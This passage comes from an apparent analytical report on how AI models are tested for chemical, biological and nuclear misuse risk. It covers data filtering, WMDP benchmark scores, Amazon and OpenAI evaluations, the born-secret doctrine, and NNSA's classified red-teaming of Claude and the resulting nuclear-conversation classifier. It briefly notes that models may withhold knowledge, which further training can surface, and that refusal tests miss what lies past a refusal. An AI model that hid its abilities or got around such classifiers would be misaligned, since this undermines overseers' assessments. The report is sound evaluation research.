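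Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few passages that slip through the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool returns. They recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) similarly point out in *DETER* that small models can go on learning a subject from the text that a filter leaves in. Their filtered models also caught up with unfiltered ones at predicting medical papers after only a little further training. This result may not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting the wording of a typical paper probably takes less specific knowledge than answering questions about its findings.

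Models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of prose give more direct evidence that related material can substitute for what is missing. Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers of such models rely on excluding the sequences of dangerous pathogens, particularly when anyone can download and modify the model, as with Evo 2. The study they describe, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. The filtered models may already have contained some of the relevant information, presumably because dangerous viruses have a lot in common with harmless organisms. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported a milder result for protein models,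 in which filtering was effective and selective but its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

The effect of filtering also depends on the kind of knowledge tested. Some WMDP questions are about what researchers observed in a particular experiment, which nobody can deduce from general biology. But someone with a good grasp of biochemistry can often work out the likely reason a procedure failed. Tests of recall will therefore tend to exaggerate how much a capable model depends on the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. General scientific reasoning is probably closer to a tendency, since a model can practise it on any subject.

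No public experiment has compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier model on long tasks with web access. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes removable modules, notes that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and that the tests measured text prediction, not practical tasks. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Until someone runs that experiment, it seems safest to treat the small-model results as good evidence about facts but weak evidence about skills.

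Evaluators often don't know whether a model was trained on hazardous biology text. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about training data, for competitive reasons and because of copyright. If a model does badly on a biology test, an outsider can't tell whether its training data lacked the relevant papers, whether it learned little from them, or whether it learned to withhold answers. Each explanation has a different implication for what a determined user could get out of the model.

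### Proposals to restrict biological data

If some abilities depend on particular data, governments could keep those data from most developers. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science*, Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data that pose particular risks when combined with AI. Their scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels, and each level adds controls to those below it. They accept that open data have generally served science and society well, and they ask governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. Axios reported in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework that would protect certain biological data the way hospitals protect health records.

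NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar approach to the tools themselves, with a risk level for each tool and checks on the people who want to use it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard, includes governing biological data and screening DNA orders among its preventive measures.

Scientists who depend on open data worry that access controls would cause delays. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia scientist, raises this concern, though its author admires the *Science* proposal. In January 2020, researchers posted the first genome of the new coronavirus online, and laboratories around the world began designing tests and vaccines from it within days. If they had needed to apply for access, even a quick approval would have delayed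 them when time mattered most. A scheme could make an exception for outbreaks, but somebody would have to decide very early that an outbreak was serious enough, and data from a dangerous new virus are the kind that the restrictions are meant to cover.

Restricting data would also affect who can evaluate models, because an independent biologist would need permission to write or check a test based on that data. A company or government could end up choosing its own evaluators. The effect would be small if the restricted set stayed as narrow as its supporters intend, and it would mostly be limited to new data, since nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

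### Fields whose literature was never public

A filtered model only roughly approximates a model trained when a field is secret. The researchers removed documents from one model's training data, but biologists had still published their findings, and decades of textbooks and news articles had drawn on them. If the field had been secret from the start, less of that material would exist, so a model would have less relevant text to learn from than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which already scored at chance without the answer options.

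That result suggests that a small model is unlikely to know a specific classified fact that never leaked. It doesn't settle how likely a frontier model is to know one, and it applies better to measurements than to methods that a good physicist could work out. Roland and colleagues' nuclear physics module doesn't help much here, because they filled it with public research papers. Deleting it shows what the open part of the science contributes, but the secret part was already missing from the model.

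Search tools matter less in a secret field because the information isn't on the web. But an insider or a thief might already have a secret document. The test with abstracts suggests that a model can use a text it never saw in training, so it might explain a stolen report to someone who couldn't otherwise understand it. An evaluator who tests only what the model knows would miss this uplift. Testing for it directly would require giving the model a real secret document, which only an evaluator with a security clearance could lawfully do, and only on a computer system approved for classified information.

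## Chemistry: published knowledge and few public tests

Chemists publish most of their science, as biologists do, but chemistry has fewer public tests of AI misuse risk. This suggests that an open literature is not enough to make the risk measurable. Bengio and colleagues list the relative neglect of chemical risk among the gaps in the evidence.

Company reports show the same imbalance. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarises its chemical and biological weapons tests in one table. Although the company describes Claude Opus 4.6 as having high levels of chemistry knowledge, every test in the table is biological, from the planning trial to questions about virology.

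*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a review by an outside auditor, Nemesys Insights. The auditor asked the model 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts graded each answer for accuracy, completeness and safety. For chemistry, Amazon had only a score from a multiple-choice test.

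### Why chemistry has fewer public tests

The law is one obstacle to public tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or using chemical weapons, and national laws apply the ban to individuals. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers may unintentionally break such laws, even by publishing a study's results. The warning applies most to realistic uplift studies, where people carry out the task. Volunteers can make a medicine as a proxy task, but success doesn't show that they could work with a substance that might kill them.

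The law also limits what anyone can find out about new chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, had a group of experts study AI during 2025. Their final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a widely cited experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues reconfigured a commercial drug-discovery model. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. If nobody has made a molecule, the open literature contains no measurement to check the prediction against, and making the molecule to test it could be illegal.

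These limits make chemical risk hard to test, but they don't explain why biology has more tests, because biologists work under a similar treaty. Biologists responded by using harmless viruses and bacteria, and chemists have harmless substitutes too. Chemists may be more cautious because the OPCW has inspectors, while the biological treaty has no equivalent body, though Bengio and colleagues don't mention this as a cause.

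Classification is a weak explanation for the same reason, since Bengio and colleagues describe classified data as a problem for both fields. They also report that evaluators sometimes withhold results entirely because they are sensitive, so there may be more chemistry tests than have been made public.

The remaining explanation is priority, and there is direct evidence for it. In February 2026, Anthropic said it prioritises biological threats with pandemic potential. It considers a chemical attack less likely to cause comparable harm, because attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks, giving the authorities chances to detect them before the total harm became catastrophic. Anthropic formed these views with help from Deloitte, SecureBio and a Frontier Model Forum workshop, and it intends to keep examining chemical threats.

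Suppose, using invented numbers, that chemical attacks are ten times as likely as biological ones, but that a biological attack would kill a thousand times as many people. A model that made biological attacks just 1% more likely would then add as much expected harm as one that doubled the number of chemical attacks. If the real gap in severity is anywhere near that large, a company with limited testing time is right to spend most of it on biology.

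But the argument is about how bad an attack would be, not how much a model helps a chemical attacker. A government that worries about attacks killing dozens of people might rank the two fields differently. The ranking also tends to persist, because a company that runs few chemistry tests is unlikely to discover that its models help more than it assumed. On the published evidence, priority explains the difference between the two fields better than law or classification does.

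### The WMDP benchmark

Amazon's multiple-choice score comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the benchmark whose biology questions also appeared in the data-filtering experiments. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Of these, 2,225 are about cybersecurity, 1,520 about biology and 412 about chemistry.

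Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality. To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is close to it or forms one component of it.

The team then removed questions that specialists flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged every question in those fields. Outside lawyers also helped the team assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, which restrict the spread of some technical information as well as goods. So even in a field with an open literature, the law affects which questions an evaluator can publish.

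The drawback of screening is that specialists remove the questions that would measure dangerous knowledge most directly. For biology, Li and colleagues checked how much this mattered by giving two models 122 of the removed questions, which they had kept private. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers used unlearning, a technique for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. The public biology questions therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones, at least for those two fairly small models. The paper reports no such check for chemistry.

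Li and colleagues also decided not to use unlearning on chemistry. They were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the models' general abilities, perhaps because much hazardous chemistry is also ordinary chemistry.

Despite its name, WMDP has no nuclear section, and Li and colleagues do not explain why. Secrecy is an obvious possible reason, but the team might also have lacked the right experts or considered the risk less urgent. Amazon's 2025 report lists a radiochemical topic among the subjects of WMDP's questions, but the benchmark's own list of categories has none.

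### What a score of 0.71 can establish

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 0.71 on a set of 408 WMDP chemistry questions. This was its best result across three settings that control how much it reasons. Two earlier Amazon models scored 0.63 and 0.66, and in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 0.60 on the original set.

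A score of 0.71 means about 290 right answers. If the model has learned some of the answers and picks at random among the four options for the rest, it has learned about 61% of all the answers (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.25 ≈ 0.71). That is roughly 250 answers, with another 40 right by chance. The number learned could be lower if some of the chemistry questions, like some of the biology ones, are easy to guess without knowing the subject. The answers have also been public since 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

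Even with these deductions, the score shows that the model has much of the published knowledge the benchmark covers. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a working sequence of steps. Like the "rule out" tests that McCaslin and colleagues describe, WMDP is most useful for ruling out risk from weak models, and a score of 0.71 is too high to rule it out for this one.

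The average score also doesn't show which kinds of questions a model gets wrong. In the original set, 130 of the 412 chemistry questions test general knowledge, 78 are about synthesis and 20 are about purification. Nova 2.0 Lite got about 118 questions wrong. Those could include every question on synthesis and purification, in which case the model would be of little use to a novice, or they could be spread across all the categories.

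The score also does not measure uplift, because Li and colleagues give no baseline scores for human chemists or for novices with a search engine. The writers used only knowledge that was safe to publish, so a patient person with internet access might find many of the answers.

Amazon's biology results suggest that a test of facts can be misleading when used alone. The company gave the same three models several biology tests, including the VCT and two others that require finding errors in laboratory protocols.

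| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry facts (WMDP) | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Biology facts (WMDP) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Protocol errors, multiple choice (ProtocolQA) | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Protocol errors, written answers (BioLP-Bench) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite have the same score on biology facts, but the newer model did about twice as well on virology troubleshooting and on the written protocol test. An evaluator who looked only at the fact scores would have missed the improvement. Amazon has no practical chemistry test, so the rise in the chemistry score from 0.63 to 0.71 could have come with a large gain in practical ability or none at all.

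The company has a second chemistry test that measures something different. Specialists collected pictures of the structures of 105 chemicals and classed them as dangerous, safe or contested. The model has to recognise each chemical, decide whether to answer a question about it, and then answer correctly or refuse. A poor result could therefore mean that the model doesn't know chemistry or that it misjudges when to refuse. The "contested" class suggests that even specialists could not always tell safe chemicals from dangerous ones.

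### A human study without chemistry figures

At least one large human study has covered chemistry. Krishna and colleagues report that Nemesys Insights tested Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. This study appears to be the planning trial that Gupta and colleagues describe. The auditor found the model to be below Amazon's risk threshold in chemistry.

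Amazon's report gives no chemistry scores to support this finding, so a reader can't tell how the participants with the model compared with those without it. A model crosses the threshold only if its expert-level instruction goes materially beyond public tools and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, so a model could improve people's plans considerably and still fall below it.

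The study nevertheless weakens the legal explanation for the shortage of tests. A company can evidently enlist hundreds of people in a planning exercise that covers chemistry, though lawyers may well object to an experiment in which volunteers make something hazardous. A planning exercise can't show whether the participants could carry out their plans, and neither of Amazon's reports describes a laboratory trial in chemistry like the one Active Site ran in biology.

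Amazon added safeguards in response to the gain the auditor found in the radiological domain. Anthropic had set that domain aside, along with nuclear weapons, because it believes that lack of materials holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge. Both companies may be right, since attackers with a better plan would still need the materials. But the result shows that a model can help most in a domain that another developer has chosen not to study closely, and the same could happen in chemistry.

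### The OPCW's review

The OPCW seems well placed to fill the gap, since it has technical staff, inspectors and a network of designated laboratories, but its working group on AI did not run an uplift trial. The group had 15 members from 14 countries and heard 26 presentations. It based its view of misuse on published research and expert briefings, and concluded that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time people need to design or modify toxic chemicals.

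The OPCW group took its ideas about testing from biology, which has a comparable literature but far more experience of testing. It cites a proposal for "red-flag" tests, which developers of biological design models would run to detect abilities that could significantly help with high-consequence misuse. The group suggests that companies selling AI software for planning chemical syntheses could run similar checks before release.

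The group also describes laboratories that now combine AI with automated equipment that people can operate remotely, which reduces the need for tacit knowledge. In Active Site's biology trial, novices had to do the work by hand, and very few finished. If machines did more of that work, a novice's lack of practical skill would offer less protection, and existing tests of a chatbot alone could underestimate the risk. These laboratories are still mostly in advanced research settings, and their long-term course is difficult to predict, according to a review the group cites.

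In its 16 recommendations, the group asks the OPCW to build its own capability to evaluate automated laboratories, to run exercises based on real uses, and to draw up a list of signs that someone is misusing AI. It also proposes that the designated laboratories, whose chemists have the specialist knowledge that a misuse test would require, help assess AI tools that detect and identify chemicals.

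## Nuclear weapons: OpenAI's tests without classified information

People outside government can't lawfully read much of the most important information about nuclear weapons, and in the United States they may not be free to work it out themselves. A company can write test questions for a model from public sources, but it has no good way to check whether they cover the hard parts of nuclear weapons work. OpenAI ran such a test in February 2025 and acknowledged this limit.

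### Restricted Data and the "born secret" doctrine

Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides to restrict it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton analysis of how the Act might apply to AI, that the rule covers a private person's independent discovery as fully as a government laboratory's.

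The first example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips wanted to show that an ordinary physics student could do this, and that the country therefore needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. His paper shows that a student could produce a design, but nobody built the device, and people without access to secret test results had little basis for saying whether it would have worked.

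The second example is a 1979 court case. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees for an article about the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, and the government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that bringing together concepts nobody had previously disclosed together was dangerous. The judge granted a preliminary injunction with some apprehension. The government dropped the case later that year, after others had published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

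The Act makes only some contact with Restricted Data a crime. A person commits a crime if they communicate, receive or tamper with the data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" violate the Act, as happened to *The Progressive*.

### Language models under the Act

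A language model that combines scattered public sources into an explanation does roughly what Morland did. Zhang and Henderson therefore think that a model that outputs instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every source was public. On their reading of the law, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

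They also raise the possibility that a model could itself be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the model) private and can filter what users see, perhaps only certain outputs would be restricted. If anyone can download the weights, the developer can't rely on a filter, and the weights might be Restricted Data as soon as training encodes the information in them. The developer might then break the law by releasing them, and could not take them back.

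Intent is the weakest part of the case against a developer, since no AI company wants to help anyone build a bomb. But Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case seems to have assumed the publisher's "reason to believe" once the government showed that the article could do harm. They add that AI companies have publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks, which would make it harder for the companies to claim they didn't foresee the harm.

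These arguments rely heavily on one preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts. The argument about outputs follows the facts of that case fairly closely. The argument about weights is weaker, because nobody can read a weapon design off a list of numbers, so a court would have to decide how easily users must be able to extract the information before the weights count as containing it.

Zhang and Henderson also argue that the Act may give the federal government exclusive authority over nuclear information. If so, it could override parts of state legislation such as SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create. States might then be unable to set their own rules for testing models on nuclear secrets.

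### What the law means for a private evaluator

An evaluator who writes nuclear questions has the same problem as Morland. To make a question hard, the evaluator combines facts from different sources, and the right answer may be something nobody has put together in public before. The answer key could then be Restricted Data, even if the evaluator has never seen a secret document. With open-ended questions, the model may also produce restricted information that the evaluator didn't anticipate and now has on file.

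Evaluators' purpose gives them a good defence, particularly if they keep the results secure and report anything alarming to the government. They seem unlikely to be prosecuted. Still, someone looking for dangerous answers can't easily claim they had no reason to expect one, and a cautious lawyer might advise against asking the questions.

Grading is even harder, because an evaluator without a clearance can check answers only against public knowledge. Hiring a former weapons scientist doesn't solve this, because the scientist can't lawfully tell the company that a secret answer is right. The government can't simply hand out a list of forbidden answers either, because the list would confirm that they are right.

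Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for this. A few large companies can talk to officials privately, but smaller developers need a defined process. Zhang and Henderson want that process to cover both downloadable models and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research with tools. OpenAI's deep research model, which searches the web and combines what it finds into long reports, is an early, limited example of such a system.

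### OpenAI's two question sets

OpenAI had already tested an earlier model, o1. According to the o1 system card, the company recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics, with experience in industry and government, to question a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. OpenAI also tested o1 on the two sets of multiple-choice questions that it later gave to deep research.

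The first set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In OpenAI's earlier tests, o1 did 20% better on it than the older GPT-4o. Deep research, which had web access, did only 3% better than o1, and every model except GPT-4o scored about the same. Either the newer models could already answer most of the questions without the web, or the information they lacked was hard to find there.

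The second set has 87 harder questions, which require expert and tacit knowledge, extra calculations and connections between fields. OpenAI describes their content as unclassified but potentially sensitive. The released version of deep research, with web access, scored highest, at 74%.

Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets of questions. None of them can be found online, so OpenAI considers them free of contamination. But OpenAI doesn't mention a second expert checking them, as was done for the WMDP questions, so the answer key may rest on one person's judgement.

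OpenAI compared deep research with other models on these questions. It reports no scores for nuclear engineers or for novices with a search engine, so the 74% score doesn't show whether the model performs above or below expert level, and it can't be converted into a figure for uplift. OpenAI did have an expert baseline for most of its biology tests.

The average also covers very different subjects. Most topics in the harder set concern radioactive material and the security of facilities, and only two concern the development of nuclear weapons or the technology for making their fuel. A score of 74% means about 64 right answers and 23 wrong ones. If the questions were spread evenly over the topics, those two would have fewer than 20 between them, so the model could have answered all of them right or all of them wrong and still scored 74%.

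### From the scores to OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI concluded from the unclassified information available to it that deep research "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons". It said that working without US classified information or Restricted Data limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. It also said that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

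The scores support the modest claim that the deep research model could answer many difficult questions about unclassified nuclear science, including some that require combining ideas from different fields. OpenAI treats such results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might improve the model's performance.

The test results don't support the claim that the model can't help. As in the example of a task with ten steps, we can infer little about the hidden steps from success on the visible ones. The model's score of 74% on the harder set is, if anything, a reason to test further, though a score of 20% would have been reassuring. Further tests would involve information that OpenAI was not allowed to use, so its conclusion must rest mostly on something else, such as the specialists' judgement or the difficulty of getting the materials.

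A score of 74% also does not show that the model is three quarters of the way to a weapon, because the questions do not measure progress through a project. A model could know every published fact in the field and still lack a result that came from decades of government experiments. The results of *Deep Ignorance* give some reason to expect this, at least of small models.

The government objected to how Morland's article combined public facts. Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to detecting whether a model can do this, because the question writer has to know the right combination in advance. A model that put together something new would get no credit. An open-ended test might reveal the ability, but the evaluator would need someone with a clearance to say whether the result was right.

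OpenAI's conclusion also covers both nuclear and radiological weapons, and secrecy matters much less for radiological ones. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material and needs no nuclear explosion, so much less of the relevant knowledge is secret. Private evaluators can therefore test that risk fairly well, as Amazon's planning trial shows. The radiological gain in that trial came from a different model and method, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's result. But it does suggest that OpenAI could have done more to test the radiological half of its claim without help from the Department of Energy.

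### The argument from control of material

OpenAI also gave a reason for thinking the risk is low that doesn't depend on what the model knows. A group can't build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, however good the advice it gets. Access to that material, and to the facilities for producing it, is "tightly controlled, expensive, and difficult to conceal".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining the material and, if it succeeds, a 10% chance of building a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. If a model raises the 10% to 50%, the overall chance becomes 1 in 20,000. The risk is still small, so the argument holds in absolute terms. But the risk is also five times larger, which is worth worrying about when the weapon could destroy a city centre.

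The calculation assumes that the model helps only with the weapon, not with getting the material. If it also doubled the chance of obtaining the material, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 10,000, ten times the original figure. OpenAI evidently takes that possibility seriously, because its harder question set covers acquiring materials, evading detection and production technology as well as weapons. Measuring how much a model helps with those steps again depends partly on information that outsiders don't have. OpenAI said a full evaluation of how nuclear and radiological material is secured would also need the Department of Energy, so the company can't fully check its own fallback argument.

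OpenAI's argument is only about fissile material, and it is strongest for small groups. A government that already has the material, or can build the plants to make it, may be held back more by a shortage of expertise, which a model could help with. The argument is weakest for radiological weapons, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources that are less closely guarded than fissile material.

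Phillips also argued for controlling material, because he thought the design was easy enough for a student, which would leave plutonium as the only real barrier. OpenAI's later documents instead describe the expertise needed for a working weapon as considerable and mostly out of public reach. If Phillips was right, a model adds little to what people can already do on paper, whereas if OpenAI is right, a model that acquired the expertise would remove a real barrier. Controlling the material is worthwhile in either case, and Zhang and Henderson wonder whether governments should rely more on such interventions and less on restricting information.

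### Nuclear risk in OpenAI's later documents

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, published in 2023, tracked nuclear threats together with chemical, biological and radiological ones. Two months after the deep research tests, OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of Research Categories, which have no thresholds requiring safeguards. Biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are Tracked Categories. OpenAI sets thresholds for each of these and must have safeguards ready before it releases a model that crosses one.

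OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, severe, new compared with what people could do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The risk must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely reflect the potential for harm. The company doesn't say which of these five criteria nuclear risk fails, but its explanation suggests that it is measurability. It says nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context" because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment. It also cites the physical barriers.

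*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to several of the framework's changes but accepts this one as sensible prioritisation, since biology is by far the largest of the four threats. That defence is fair if the nuclear risk is low, but being unable to measure a risk doesn't show that it is low, and a company that stops tracking the risk for that reason will have trouble noticing if it rises.

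OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and it tests whether they do. These tests largely avoid the problem of secret answers, because a grader can see that a model has refused without knowing the right answer. But they don't measure how much the model could help someone who got past the refusals. If a model turned out to have a dangerous nuclear ability, the framework calls for stronger safeguards in consultation with the US government.

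The company's reports on new models since then follow the shorter list. As a precaution, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both give ratings for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Astra, at the time the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released, reached the highest level, Critical, in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Its card's assessment of dangerous capabilities includes ten biological tests, two of which OpenAI is retiring, and no nuclear tests.

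New laws have led OpenAI to address nuclear risk again, though in a limited way. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, including nuclear and radiological attacks. But the two higher tiers on its scale of weapons risk mention only biological and chemical threats. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI repeats that nobody can fully study them outside a classified context and says it will keep developing threat models and consulting national security officials.

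Those consultations may have included tests that neither side can publish, so the lack of nuclear results in the GPT-6 card doesn't show that nobody tested the model. The 74% from February 2025 is still the most specific public figure in these documents for an OpenAI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, but that model is several generations old.

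## Nuclear weapons: the US government's tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began testing Anthropic's Claude in April 2024. Its staff can lawfully use classified information. OpenAI, which had to do without that information, said in February 2025 that a full nuclear evaluation would need the Department of Energy.

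The public has learned very little about Claude from these tests because the findings are secret. Anthropic has published results for a separate program, which it built with NNSA's help to spot worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

### A commercial model on a Top Secret system

In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA staff had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. The pilot also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

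The tests had to take place on a secure system. Testers who understand weapons design will probably reveal secret facts in their questions, and a correct answer from the model might itself be Restricted Data. Neither can lawfully pass through a company's ordinary servers, so Anthropic had to bring Claude to the government, which it did through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

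Anthropic told Axios that it would not disclose the pilot's findings because they were sensitive, but that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Anthropic's public accounts don't mention a baseline, so even the secret results may not include a figure for uplift. They could still show whether Claude ever produced a correct classified fact, which no uncleared evaluator can determine.

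### What the 2024 memorandum asked for

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) was meant to turn this kind of pilot into a permanent programme. It divided the work roughly according to how secret each field is. The Commerce Department would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others. The memorandum gave the lead on nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead.

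NNSA had 120 days to try to develop "rapid systematic testing" of whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The White House wanted facilities that could run classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and secret information about threats. It also asked for automated evaluations that NNSA would update regularly and an interface for human red-teamers. NNSA would also need the technical and legal means to move models into the facilities quickly and securely, including companies' private models and those that anyone can download.

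The department was to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model within 180 days, and within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at a suitable classification level. Testers would examine the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve its performance. Further training can also reveal knowledge that a model withholds by refusing to answer.

The department would then report to the President within 270 days and at least once a year after that. Each report would summarise the findings, recommend any corrective action, and assess whether the testing methods were good enough. Corrective action could include steps to stop a model from disclosing Restricted Data, so the government evidently took seriously the possibility Zhang and Henderson raise, that a model could communicate nuclear secrets. The memorandum did not call for a public version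 of the reports.

It also told agencies to consider how AI might affect what they should declassify, because AI systems had already extracted new information from redacted and anonymised data. If models get better at this, a document that was safe to release in 2024 may not be safe later, and the government will find it harder to keep secret knowledge separate from public knowledge.

All these deadlines fell after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Axios had reported that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, but the partnership between NNSA and Anthropic did, at least at first.

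### From secret knowledge to a classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA and the department's national laboratories to build a program, called a classifier, that separates concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as energy, medicine and policy.

By then, NNSA staff had spent a year red-teaming Claude. They used what they learned to write a list of indicators that a conversation may be concerning, and they kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff could then build the classifier without learning the secrets behind the list.

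NNSA presumably had to leave out of the list any indicator that would itself reveal a secret, and those might be some of the most informative ones. It is hard to estimate how much these omissions matter, because NNSA can't tell Anthropic what is missing.

The two sides also needed to check that the classifier worked, but NNSA couldn't share classified examples and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations. They instead used synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples that NNSA provided. A company spokesperson said there were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

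This arrangement lets a company without security clearance make some use of classified knowledge. NNSA has to say only whether a conversation is concerning, which reveals far less than saying whether a technical answer is correct.

### What the test results mean

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts of each kind, but the three percentages largely determine it. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so 5.2% of the concerning prompts must equal 3.8% of the whole set. About 73% of the set was therefore concerning (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). A set of 316 prompts would reproduce all three percentages:

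| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

These counts are reconstructed and may differ slightly from the real ones, but they show that the result for harmless prompts is probably based on fewer than 100 examples.

The overall accuracy of 96.2% is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the share of concerning prompts in the test set. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% on this set, and one that flagged nothing would score close to 100% on real traffic, where concerning conversations are rare.

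If the prompts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 91% to 97%. Zero false flags out of 85 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Both ranges are too narrow, because prompts generated from the same examples probably resemble one another, so 316 of them provide less information than 316 unrelated conversations.

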